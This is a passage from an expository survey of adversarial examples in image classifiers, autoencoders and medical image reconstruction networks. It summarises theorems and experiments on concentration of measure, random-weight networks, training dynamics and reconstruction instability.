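Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit numerically, using generators with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. On CIFAR-10, any classifier must have a label-changing perturbation no longer than 10% of the typical picture length for at least a quarter of the generated pictures. For actual networks, the corresponding length was 0.02% after ordinary training and 0.2%, a fiftieth of the limit, after adversarial training. On SVHN, the limit was 36%, and the lengths for actual networks were between 0.39% and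 1.4%.

Part of that gap comes from a pessimistic estimate of how far the generator stretches distances. In the space of lists, where stretching doesn't matter, the CIFAR-10 limit was only four to six times as large as the measured values. Still, a limit this far above the measured values can't explain why the networks are fragile.

The theorem also applies to a person who labels the pictures. If only large perturbations change a person's label, natural photographs can't come from a very smooth generator with very many inputs.

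### Errors in any concentrated space

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) returns to genuine errors, as in the two-spheres problem, but replaces the sphere with any space that has *concentration of measure*, where nearly all points lie close to any set that isn't too small. Let α(b) be the largest share of points that can lie further than b from a set containing at least half of all points. In a concentrated space, α(b) falls quickly as b grows.

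Suppose a classifier's error rate is above α(b). The first step is to show that more than half of all points lie within b of an error. If they didn't, the points further than b from every error would make up at least half of the space. Expanding this set by b would leave out at most a share α(b) of the space, which is too little to hold all the errors. Some error would then lie within b of a point in the set, which is a contradiction. The second step is to expand the set of points within b of an error once more, so that it covers almost the whole space.

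In the cube, α(b) is at most exp(−πb²). If a classifier errs on 1% of evenly spread points, more than half of all such points therefore lie within about 1.21 of an error, and 99% lie within about 2.42.

This argument gives somewhat longer distances than exact isoperimetric results, but it covers many more spaces, including any in which the n values are independent. In those spaces, changing a number of values proportional to √n is enough to reach an error. Shafahi and colleagues had suggested that such perturbations might exist but be too hard to compute. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) rules this out for independent values by giving attacks whose running time grows only polynomially with n. However, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

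### Does a larger picture make the limit worse?

In high dimension, the cube theorem's guarantee stops being useful if a class is even slightly concentrated. Suppose a class stays within a cube whose sides are 0.9 long instead of 1. At n = 3,072, this cube has less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the full cube's volume, so U is at least 10¹⁴⁰. The formula then guarantees nothing for ε below about 10, which is nearly six times the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. If the pictures lie on a data manifold with no volume, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues point out that adding a little noise to each picture gives the class some volume, but its density may still be enormous.

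To separate the effect of dimension from that of crowding, they enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. The new picture has b² times as many values, and its Euclidean norm is b times as large. They prove that the best possible robustness also grows by exactly a factor of b, so robustness relative to the picture's norm stays the same.

The proof converts classifiers between small and large digits. Any large-digit classifier can label small digits once they are enlarged. Enlarging copies each pixel's change into b² pixels, which multiplies the perturbation's ℓ2 length by b. If every small-digit classifier fails within ε, so does this combination of enlargement and classifier, which means the large-digit classifier fails within bε. In the other direction, a small-digit classifier can label large digits after each block of pixels is averaged. Averaging shrinks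 a perturbation of length bε to at most ε, so the resulting large-digit classifier is at least as hard to fool, after scaling, as the small-digit one. The crowding increases just enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions.

With ordinary training, however, networks for the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those for the original ones. The theorem implies that this must be a weakness of the training. Adversarial training largely removed it. The length of the perturbations needed to fool the networks then about doubled from the original digits to the 56 × 56 digits, and doubled again for the 112 × 112 digits.

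Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10. Both tasks have ten classes and almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072). CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to neighbouring pixels being less strongly correlated in photographs than in enlarged digits, which spreads the classes out more and makes U smaller. The result fits their theorem, but the experiment compared particular networks, not the theoretical limits. Photographs are also harder to classify, which could account for much of the difference.

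### Crowded and well-separated classes

Crowding is necessary for robustness. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove this for inputs in a ball of radius 1, where an attacker may move each input by up to ε in ℓ2 length. A classifier can be robust on nearly all inputs only if at least one class has nearly all its points in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the input dimension n.

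The reason is again isoperimetric. Expanding the safe points of a class by ε gives a set whose points all have the same label, and this set must fit inside the ball. If the safe points themselves form a ball, its radius can be at most 1 − ε, so it fills at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume. A ball grows less when expanded than any other shape of the same volume, so safe points in any other arrangement must fill even less. With ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the share is again below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

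So a class can't be both spread out and safe. Pal and colleagues call the crowded classes "concentrated", which is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call them "localized".

Localized classes can still overlap, and then no classifier can tell them apart. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated, and show that a robust classifier exists when both conditions hold. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang and colleagues, 2020) checked a simple form of separation on four image collections and found that the distance between pictures with different labels is much more than twice the size of the perturbations researchers normally allow.

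With such a gap, a robust classifier is easy to write down. For two classes, compute

s(x) = (distance from x to the second class − distance from x to the first class) / 2r,

and return the first class if s(x) is positive. At any point of the first class, s is at least 1. Moving the point by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so s changes by at most t/r. It therefore stays positive for every perturbation shorter than r, and the same holds for the second class with the signs reversed.

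This shows that a classifier can be robust on the known pictures. But the rule depends on the distance to every picture of a class, including those nobody has taken yet. A finite collection always has a gap between classes if no picture appears under two labels, and a larger collection might have a narrower gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that also work on new data, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

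### Measuring the limit on real collections

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, asked how robust a classifier with a given error rate could be if its errors were placed as favorably as possible. They searched for a region that contains that share of the pictures and lies within ε of as few others as possible. For the ℓ∞ norm, they grouped the most densely packed pictures into clusters, drew a box around each cluster, and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They chose the boxes using the training pictures and measured the result on the test pictures.

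The table compares these regions with networks trained to be robust. The last two columns show the share of test pictures that are in error without a perturbation and the share that an attacker can turn into errors.

| Collection and limit | Errors from | No perturbation | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Network of Mądry and colleagues | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| | Best region found | 1.35% | 8.28% |
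| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | Another robust network | 1.00% | 20.00% |
| | Best region found | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Network of Mądry and colleagues | 12.70% | 52.96% |
| | Best region found | 14.22% | 29.21% |

The network is close to the best region on MNIST under the ℓ∞ norm but far from it in the other two cases, so concentration of measure can't account for most of its errors there. When the researchers required an error rate of only about 5% on CIFAR-10, the best region grew from 5.94% to 18.13% under attack.

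The search covered only regions made from boxes (or balls, for ℓ2), so the true limits may be lower still. The best network on RobustBench has since beaten one of these figures, with errors on 26.29% of CIFAR-10 pictures under attack at 8/255, compared with 29.21% for the region in the table. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that even where such a region exists, learning a classifier whose errors are exactly that region could be very hard or even impossible.

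### Sharper photographs, weaker networks

MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny, and enlarging MNIST digits adds no detail, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution pictures to several sizes. They used three collections: vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30, and computer-generated pictures sorted by which of ten programs made them.

They first measured how localized each class is by fitting a box around its pictures, aligned with the directions in which the pictures vary most. If the box has volume v, the class's localization is λ = −ln(v)/n. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, and the other two collections showed the same trend. So as resolution increases, the part of the cube that the classes take up shrinks at least exponentially with n.

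At λ = 0.80, the cube theorem guarantees nothing until the root-mean-square change per value reaches about 0.5, half the full range. Real attacks in the study needed about 0.01 or less. The value of λ is uncertain because each class had only a few hundred to a few thousand original pictures, and the researchers had to make more by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the theorem to explain these attacks.

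The sharper food and generated pictures were easier to attack, although localization alone should have made them safer. The researchers trained 192 networks, covering four designs, four resolutions, all three collections, and either ordinary training or one of three defences. They then measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool each network on 90% of the pictures it had labelled correctly. As the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, this change fell for the most robust network at each size, by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for generated pictures.

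How dramatic this looks depends on the unit. The larger pictures have 39 times as many values, so the ℓ2 length of the perturbations rose by a factor of about 2.6 for food and 1.3 for generated pictures. But the ℓ2 length of the pictures themselves rose by a factor of about 6, so the perturbations shrank relative to the pictures.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks. The averaging half of the proof about enlarged digits suggests that the cause is the networks' design. Someone with a robust 64 × 64 network can label a 256 × 256 photograph by averaging each 4 × 4 block and giving the network the result. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker must change the photograph at least as much per value as the averaged copy. The best possible classifier for sharp photographs is therefore no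 easier to fool, measured per value, than the best one for averaged copies. It may have to ignore fine detail and lose some accuracy, but the decline that the study measured doesn't follow from any universal law.

### An ill-posed question

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the distribution of the data, the norm and what the attacker may do. For example, the classifier that looks at a single value is close to the best possible under the ℓ∞ norm for evenly spread points, but an attacker who may set one value freely can always change its label. Nobody knows the distribution of photographs, so nobody can calculate their limit. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the limit for complex images is worse than intuition suggests, but the later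 measurements of localization and separation allow for a much more robust classifier than anyone has trained.

These theorems don't determine what a perturbation looks like, because their proofs only compare volumes. They show that a point with another label lies within ε of the input, but not in which direction. If the true classes are two half-spheres and the classifier is perfect, the shortest perturbation moves the input only along the axis that distinguishes the classes, so the change reflects the meaning of the new class. The same bound holds for a classifier with an irregular, arbitrary boundary on the same sphere, but its perturbations may have no meaning.

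Even if the attacker can use only pictures that a generator can produce, the altered picture might show a convincing cat, or an ordinary dog that the classifier labels a cat. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that they limit the norm of the change, not how visible it is. A proof that covers every classifier can't show what a perturbation contains, because that depends on where a particular network's weights put the boundary.

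## Networks with random weights, and what training changes

The proofs about every classifier depend on how the data fill the cube, while an attack on a trained network is evidence about that network only. A claim of intermediate scope is that most networks of a given architecture are easy to fool, whatever the data. Theorists make "most" precise by drawing the weights at random, which is also how training normally begins.

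### One step to the boundary

Take a network with d inputs, one layer of k hidden ReLUs and a single score whose sign decides the label:

f(x) = (1/√k) · [ a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_k ReLU(w_k·x) ].

Each a_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries of each weight vector w_i come from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, so each w_i has length about 1. The input x has length √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1.

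The score typically has a magnitude of about √(1/2), or 0.71. Each w_i·x is a sum of d random terms and has a standard deviation of 1. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, which halves the average square to 1/2. Because the signs a_i are random, the sum of the k terms grows as √k, and the factor 1/√k cancels that growth.

The gradient's length is also of order one. The gradient is the sum of a_i w_i/√k over the hidden units that are on. About half the units are on, and their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the length is again about 0.71.

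If the gradient stays the same along the way, a step of length t in the right direction moves the score by 0.71t towards zero. A step of about 1 typically flips the label, and a step of 2 is enough for roughly 95% of such networks. The input has length √d, so a step of about 1 is about 1/√d of that length, or 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 picture.

The gradient changes only when hidden units switch on or off. A step of length 1 moves a unit's input w_i·x by about 1/55, so only the roughly one unit in 170 whose input was already very close to zero can switch. Together, these units change the gradient by about a tenth of its length. This count assumes that the step is chosen without looking at the weights, but an attacker uses the weights to choose it. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) cover this case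 by bounding the change for all short steps at once. They lay a fine grid over the possible steps and show that a large change is so unlikely at each grid point that it probably happens at none of them. Then they bound how many units can switch between neighbouring grid points. For ReLUs, their proof needs somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many.

In simulations of networks with more than 50 input dimensions and 50 hidden units, a gradient step flipped the label of every random input tested. The necessary step size hardly depended on either number. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were wide enough.

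Bubeck and colleagues also point out that the attacker doesn't need the gradient at x. The sum of all the vectors a_i w_i gives a single direction that works for different inputs. Moving along it changes the score by about 0.5 per unit of length, compared with 0.71 along the gradient, so the step must be about 1.4 times as long.

### Other depths and widths

The same reasoning shows how the effect of a small perturbation depends on image size. As with a linear classifier, changing every input value by up to ε can move the score by about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁. With random weights, each of the gradient's d entries is of size 1/√d, so the effect grows like √d. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove this for nearly all common feedforward designs at the start of training in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They attribute the growth to the networks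 rather than the images, because neighbouring pixels become more similar as resolution increases, which should, if anything, make higher-resolution images less vulnerable.

In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind for ℓ2 perturbations. It covers deep networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their attack follows the gradient as it changes, so the gradient can vary as long as its norm stays large. It does stay large in a narrowing network, because enough units remain on near x for each layer to pass on changes in every direction. The perturbation again has relative size 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

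Their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these the interesting cases, because people classify photographs without being fooled by tiny changes. They also ran a small test on networks trained to tell even digits from odd ones. With MNIST digits scaled to a length of 28, most of the perturbations they found were a few units long.

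*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) showed that the layers don't have to narrow. Its theorem covers any fixed depth and a wide range of widths, and a single gradient step is enough to flip the label. The constants get worse as depth grows, and the result fails for extremely deep networks. Each wide random ReLU layer brings inputs closer together in direction. Two inputs at right angles leave the first layer about 71° apart and the second about 60° apart. With at least d³ layers of suitable width (about 29 billion for CIFAR-10), the score is probably almost the same for every input of a given length. No perturbation that keeps the length can then flip the score's sign, but only because the network gives every input the same label.

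Exponentially wide networks might still have been safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) rules this out for networks of any width and for a broad family of hidden units. The proof shows that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, but not in every direction around x. This is hard to show directly because the gradient depends on the same weights as the score. In the two-layer case, the gradient at x depends on which hidden units are on, which in turn depends only on the part of each weight vector that lies along x. The rest of each weight vector is still random, so the proof can treat it as freshly drawn.

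The calculation also shows that the gradient is a small multiple of x plus independent Gaussian noise in the remaining directions. The perturbation for a random fully connected network therefore looks like static. There is nothing for it to resemble, because an untrained network's labels don't mean anything.

### Convolutional networks

Most image networks are convolutional. The earlier proofs don't apply to them because a convolutional layer reuses its weights at every position, so it has far fewer independent random weights than a fully connected layer of the same size.

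The proof in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a symmetry. Rotating the list of values at every position in the same way, and rotating the random weights to match, leaves the distribution of networks unchanged. A theorem about expanding sets of rotations, much like the one for spheres, then implies that some small rotation of this kind flips the input's label. The proof gives no method for finding that rotation. The size of the perturbation depends on the number of values at each position, and a colour photograph has only three, so the guarantee is almost uninformative for raw pictures.

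In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a smaller perturbation is enough to change the label than earlier work had shown. If the input's values are at most 1 in absolute value and mostly not close to zero, a single gradient step of relative size about 1/√N flips the label with probability at least 95%, where N is the total number of input values. Up to a constant, this perturbation is as small as in the fully connected case. The bound is essentially the best possible, because even a random linear score needs a change of that order.

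Their assumptions are stricter:

- The depth is fixed, and the number of values per position can't grow too quickly from layer to layer.
- Every layer, including the input, has at least a constant times log P values per position, where P is the number of positions.
- The hidden units are smooth, which excludes the ReLU itself but allows smooth versions of it. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the ReLU case is also true.

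As their resolution increases, photographs eventually stop meeting the second condition, because they have more positions but still only three colour values at each.

### Eleven pixels

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) study trained ReLU networks in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, but measure perturbations by the number of input values changed. They argue that changing about m well-chosen values is enough to make a network with m classes produce any target label.

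Suppose an attacker may change only m values of a picture x, where m is the number of scores the network outputs, and wants x to get the label of another picture y. As x moves to y along a straight line, the scores trace a path of straight segments. The attacker tries to make the scores follow the same path by changing only the m free values. Until a ReLU switches, the map from these values to the scores is linear, and the attacker can normally invert it to find the necessary change. When a ReLU switches, the attacker computes the new linear map and continues. At the end, the altered picture has exactly the same scores as y but differs from x in only m values.

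Sometimes following the new map takes the attacker straight back across the switching point, and the search gets stuck. One extra free value usually lets it continue. On an MNIST network with 95.72% accuracy, Shamir and colleagues changed the label of a 7 to every other digit using the same 11 of 784 pixels, but the method failed with ten.

These perturbations can change each value by any amount, so the results may fall outside the range of valid pixels. Daniely and Schacham make this objection with a linear example. If pixels lie between −1 and 1 and no weight exceeds 1/28, cancelling a score of 1 with 11 pixels requires an average change of at least 2.5 per pixel, but the range is only 2 wide. Shamir and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can't remove such perturbations. This is compatible with the exact proofs of robustness for MNIST networks, because those proofs cover only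 perturbations that limit the size of each change.

### Does training keep the weakness?

None of the theorems about random weights involves accuracy, and training could in principle remove the vulnerability to small perturbations. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

Experiments by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that much of a network's initial behaviour survives training. After both ordinary and adversarial training, vulnerability still increased with picture size, and this effect faded only when they strongly penalised large gradients. Gradients also differed noticeably between training and test pictures, so they suspected that a network tends to return to its initial kind of gradients away from the training pictures. Continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum sometimes raised test accuracy a little further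 but severely damaged robustness.

Training can also introduce a weakness. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) that gradient training makes two-layer ReLU networks vulnerable to small perturbations when the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, even though a robust network would fit the same data.

A small case shows how that can happen. Take 50 training inputs with 3,072 values each, 25 per class, all exactly perpendicular and of length 55.4. One possible network has a hidden unit for every example, with a threshold that keeps the unit off unless the input is close to that example:

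f(x) = sum over i of y_i ReLU(2 x_i·x/d − 1),

where y_i is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. No perturbation shorter than 27.7, half the length of the input, changes the label of a training example.

Another network has only two hidden units. One responds to the sum of the first class's examples, the other responds to the sum of the second's, and the score is the difference between their outputs. This network gives every training example the same score as the first network. But adding half the difference between the two class averages, a perturbation of length 7.8, brings any example to the boundary. With more examples, the averages shrink and so does the perturbation.

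Gradient training favours the second kind of solution because it needs much smaller weights. Once a network with a standard loss fits its data, further training mostly enlarges the scores, and the network tends towards the weights with the smallest total squared size that give every example a fixed margin. The 50 thresholds make this total about 280 times as large for the robust network. Vardi and colleagues prove that, in their setting, every network satisfying the conditions for such a smallest-weight solution is fragile.

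Montanari and Wu note that the theorem applies when there are at most about √d training examples. For CIFAR-10 that limit is about 55, while the actual training set has 50,000. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the idea to clustered data, where the trained network also labels new points correctly but is still easy to fool. Both results concern two-layer networks.

A robust network may also have to be larger. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) show that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional data with error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least √(nd/p), up to constant and logarithmic factors. About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, which is 154 million for CIFAR-10. The law assumes concentrated data and holds for any training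 method. It gives only a necessary condition, since a large enough network can still learn a fragile solution.

### Directions that the data never use

Ordinary training does not determine a network's weights along directions in which the data have no component. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) analyse the extreme case, where all inputs lie exactly on a linear subspace.

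Each training step adds multiples of training inputs to a hidden unit's weight vector. If every input lies in the subspace, so does every change to the weights, and the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value. This part doesn't affect the unit's output on any training or test input, because its product with each of them is zero, but it can once an attacker perturbs an input out of the subspace.

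If the data for the random network above use only half of the directions, the frozen half of the weights contributes a gradient of length about 0.5. If training gives an example a score of 1 and leaves about half the units on, a step of length 2 out of the data's subspace is enough to cancel the score. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the trained network more robust in these directions. The penalty should help because it shrinks all the weights, including those that the data don't affect.

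Photographs vary very little along many directions, though they vary at least slightly along all of them. Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, attribute fragility to slow learning in these low-variance directions. Gradient descent adjusts a weight at a speed roughly proportional to the variance of the data along its direction, and the direction of greatest variance limits the step size. A direction with a ten-thousandth of the greatest variance therefore needs about 10,000 times as many steps.

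This does no harm if the high-variance directions separate the classes. If they don't, training first reduces the loss along those directions, and can reduce it further only by fitting the low-variance ones. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparability* (2024) distinguishes the same two cases in its convergence proof, which shows that gradient descent reaches a target loss faster when the high-variance weights alone are enough. Most training stops long before the weights on the low-variance directions have converged.

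Further training could move a classifier's boundary farther from the data even after every point is labeled correctly. For example, let x_1 vary between −1 and 1 in both classes, and let x_2 be +0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. A half-trained classifier that uses the sign of x_1 + 20x_2 labels every point correctly, but its boundary passes within 0.05 of some of them. A classifier that uses only the sign of x_2 has a boundary 0.1 away from every point. No boundary can be more than 0.1 from both classes, because the classes are only 0.2 apart.

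Tanay and Griffin had attributed fragility to weight on low-variance directions. The two accounts are compatible, because such weight is harmful when the main directions already separate the classes but necessary when they don't. Which case applies to photographs is an empirical question. Haldar and colleagues report that much longer training, or second-order methods that correct for differences in variance, clearly improved robustness without adversarial training. This seems to contradict Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that extended training reduced robustness. Network design may explain some of the conflict, since Haldar and colleagues found that batch normalization, a common rescaling of a network's internal values, suppressed the gains.

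### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that the decision boundary runs almost parallel to the data manifold and very close to it, rather than cutting across it to separate pictures of dogs from pictures of cats. In their model, early training brings the boundary near the pictures, and later training bends it into shallow dimples, so that it passes just above the pictures of one class and just below those of the other. The network can form these dimples because the input space has thousands of dimensions beyond those of the manifold, and they take less bending than walls between intermingled classes would.

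The shortest way to the boundary is then a small step perpendicular to the manifold. Moving along the manifold from a dog to a cat is a much longer path. To support this, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold around each picture with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress pictures and rebuild them. Attacks restricted to the estimated manifold needed much larger perturbations than attacks perpendicular to it.

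But almost any restriction on the attacker's directions would make the required perturbation longer. By Fawzi and colleagues' formula for random directions, an attacker limited to 100 of 3,072 dimensions needs a perturbation about 5.5 times as long, even if the 100 directions have nothing to do with the data. The comparison therefore supports the model only to the extent that on-manifold perturbations are longer than those in a random subspace of the same dimension. The model also can't cover every case, since the trained networks in the two-spheres problem made errors on the manifold itself.

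### What the perturbation should contain

These off-manifold explanations predict different things about semantic content. If the weakness comes from weights left over from the random start, the perturbation should fail the viewing, judgement and learner tests. It also shouldn't work on a network with a different random start, because two random directions in high dimension are almost perpendicular. Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations do transfer, even between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, so leftover starting weights can't be the whole explanation.

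In the dimpled manifold model, a short perturbation is mostly perpendicular to the manifold, so it should look meaningless. A perturbation confined to the manifold should be larger and resemble the new class, because the image has to stay plausible as it changes.

Haldar and colleagues' account allows a third outcome, in which a perturbation looks like speckle but still passes the learner test. This could happen along low-variance directions, which can hold real differences between classes that are too faint for people to notice. The two-unit network in the perpendicular example behaves similarly, although its perturbation stays within the span of the training data. That perturbation is half the difference between the class averages, so it includes a small contribution from every training example and may not look like any of them.

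## Autoencoders and medical scans: perturbations that change a reconstruction

Autoencoders compress an image and rebuild it, and other networks turn a medical scanner's raw measurements into an image. Both output an image instead of a label, so the question about the smallest perturbation has to be restated.

### Why a threshold is necessary

Let f be the network, x its input and δ the perturbation. One version of the question is how far the output can move when the input changes by at most ε:

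M(ε) = max ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ such that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The targeted version fixes a picture t in advance and looks for the smallest δ that brings f(x + δ) close to t.

A reconstruction changes continuously with the input, whereas a classifier's label jumps at the decision boundary, even though the scores that determine it are also continuous. If f is linear and stretches vectors by a factor of at most s, the largest change that a perturbation of size ε can cause is M(ε) = sε, so halving the perturbation halves that change. Because almost any perturbation changes the output a little, the claim that a small perturbation can always change it is trivial unless we specify how large a change counts.

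Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, applied this idea to medical scans. The closest analogue of r(x) is the shortest perturbation that moves the output by at least a threshold τ. Antun and colleagues point out that such a perturbation may not exist if τ is too large. For a linear f, the shortest one has length τ/s, so this length depends only on the stretch factor s and on how large an error matters to the person using the image.

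### Attacking the code of an autoencoder

An autoencoder's *encoder* turns a picture into a short list of numbers, the *code*, and its *decoder* turns the code back into a picture. Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, tried to alter a picture slightly so that the autoencoder would return a completely different one. When they steered the output directly, it only became blurred. They therefore attacked the code, minimising

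D(encoder(x + δ), z_t) + C‖δ‖,

where z_t is the code of the target picture, D measures the difference between two codes, and C is the price of length. For ordinary autoencoders, D was the Euclidean distance. They also attacked *variational* autoencoders, whose encoder gives a bell curve for each number in the code, and there D measured the difference between probability distributions.

In an attack on a classifier, one can search for the value of C at which the label just changes. An autoencoder outputs no label, so Tabacof and colleagues tried 100 values of C for each of 25 pairs of pictures. They did this for MNIST digits, with codes of 20 numbers, and for SVHN house numbers, with codes of 100. They measured the perturbation's length as a share of the distance between the original and the target. At a share of 1, an attacker can replace the original with the target, so the attack is interesting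 only well below that.

As the perturbation grew, the output approached the target roughly in proportion, with no sudden drop. It stopped getting closer once it was essentially the autoencoder's normal reconstruction of the target, well before a share of 1. The MNIST autoencoders were much more resistant than the SVHN ones. Perturbations as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions almost unchanged. With a hand-picked C, however, the researchers found cases where the altered picture still resembled the original while the output approached the target.

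They then repeated the experiment on classifiers. As the perturbation grew, the target class's probability jumped suddenly, but its logit, or raw score, rose steadily. Suppose a perturbation to a two-class network gradually moves the target's logit from 10 below the other class's to 10 above it. The target's probability rises from 12% to 88% as the difference moves from −2 to 2, a fifth of the total change. The classifier therefore responds about as gradually as the autoencoder until the final step, which converts logits to probabilities. An attacker can change the label by making the target's logit the highest by a small margin.

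An attack on an autoencoder has to set many numbers at once, which is a second reason why a whole picture is harder to change than a label. If the gradients of 20 code values are perpendicular and equally long, moving all 20 by the same amount takes a perturbation √20, or about 4.5, times the length needed to move one. Real codes won't fit these assumptions exactly.

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) had more success with a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder whose training includes a second network that judges whether pictures look real. On MNIST, the paper's attack on the code used perturbations with an average ℓ2 length of 2.96, and the VAE-GAN reconstructed nearly every digit as a 0 when that was the target. Random noise of similar size made no significant difference. Carlini and Wagner needed an average length of 1.76 to make a classifier give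 a digit a randomly chosen label. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and Kos and colleagues didn't search for the shortest perturbation for each digit.

In another attack, they trained a classifier to identify the digit from the VAE-GAN's code, then perturbed pictures to make it output a target label. This worked every time, but many of the reconstructions didn't show the target digit. In those cases, the code changed enough to change the label, but too little, or in the wrong direction, to produce the target digit in the reconstruction.

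Steering the output directly also worked in some cases. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, it gave slightly better results than the attack on the code, but on SVHN only about 5 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros, compared with about 85 for the attack on the code. Tabacof and colleagues' earlier failure may therefore have come from their search rather than from a general resistance of autoencoders.

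Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, attacked a network that reads finished CT images, rates how confident a person would be that a small object is present, and estimates the object's position. Because the position output is continuous, they divided its errors into three grades so that they could count successful attacks. A one-step gradient attack changed the confidence rating in up to 75% of cases, but the position grade in only about 25% to 42%. A stronger attack succeeded about half the time on both outputs, so the position output's apparent extra robustness depended partly on the attack.

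### Recovering a scan from too few measurements

An MRI scanner measures how strongly wave patterns of different spacings and directions are present in an image. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray energy the body absorbs along many lines. Both kinds of measurement can be written as y = Ax, where x is the image, A describes the scanner and y is the list of measurements. Taking fewer measurements shortens an MRI scan or lowers the X-ray dose of a CT scan, but it can leave many images that fit the same data.

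Classical methods choose the simplest of these images, for example the one with the fewest edges. Neural networks learn from examples what a likely image looks like. Antun and colleagues tested six such networks by searching for a δ that makes

½‖f(A(x + δ)) − f(Ax)‖² − (λ/2)‖δ‖²

as large as possible, where λ is the price of length. They also added small visible details, such as letters and card symbols, and varied the number of measurements. A dash marks a combination that their main article doesn't illustrate.

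| Network | Scanner and share of measurements | Tiny perturbation | Small added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | MRI, 60% | Severe distortion | Recovered | Can't use them |
| Deep MRI | MRI, 33% | Severe artefacts | Recovered | Better image |
| DAGAN | MRI, 20% | – | Heavily blurred | Worse image |
| MRI-VN | MRI, 15%, with 15 coils | Severe artefacts | Partly blurred | No improvement |
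| Med 50 | CT, 50 views | Moderate instability | – | Worse image |
| Ell 50 | CT, 50 views | – | Lost | Much worse image |

Deep MRI was tested with three perturbations of increasing size. The largest made the reconstruction almost unrecognisable, so a doctor would reject it. The smallest was invisible in the input but produced false features that a doctor could easily mistake for real ones, so it might do more harm in practice.

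The same false features remained when Antun and colleagues added a random vector a quarter as long as this smallest perturbation. They infer that harmful perturbations fill a region and aren't necessarily rare. But a region can have positive volume and still be so small that random noise almost never reaches it, as with the errors in the two-spheres problem. The experiment doesn't establish how often a real scanner would produce such a perturbation.

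The researchers gave the same perturbed data to classical methods, which were barely affected. The measurements therefore still held enough information for a good image. But the perturbations had been designed to fool the networks, and a fair comparison would also need perturbations designed to fool the classical methods.

### Two images with nearly the same measurements

Some instability is unavoidable for any method that is accurate on too many images. Suppose two images are a distance D apart but their measurements differ by only ε. If a method recovers each image with an error of at most η, its two outputs must be at least D − 2η apart. A change of ε in its input therefore moves its output by at least D − 2η, and the stretch factor is at least

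(D − 2η)/ε.
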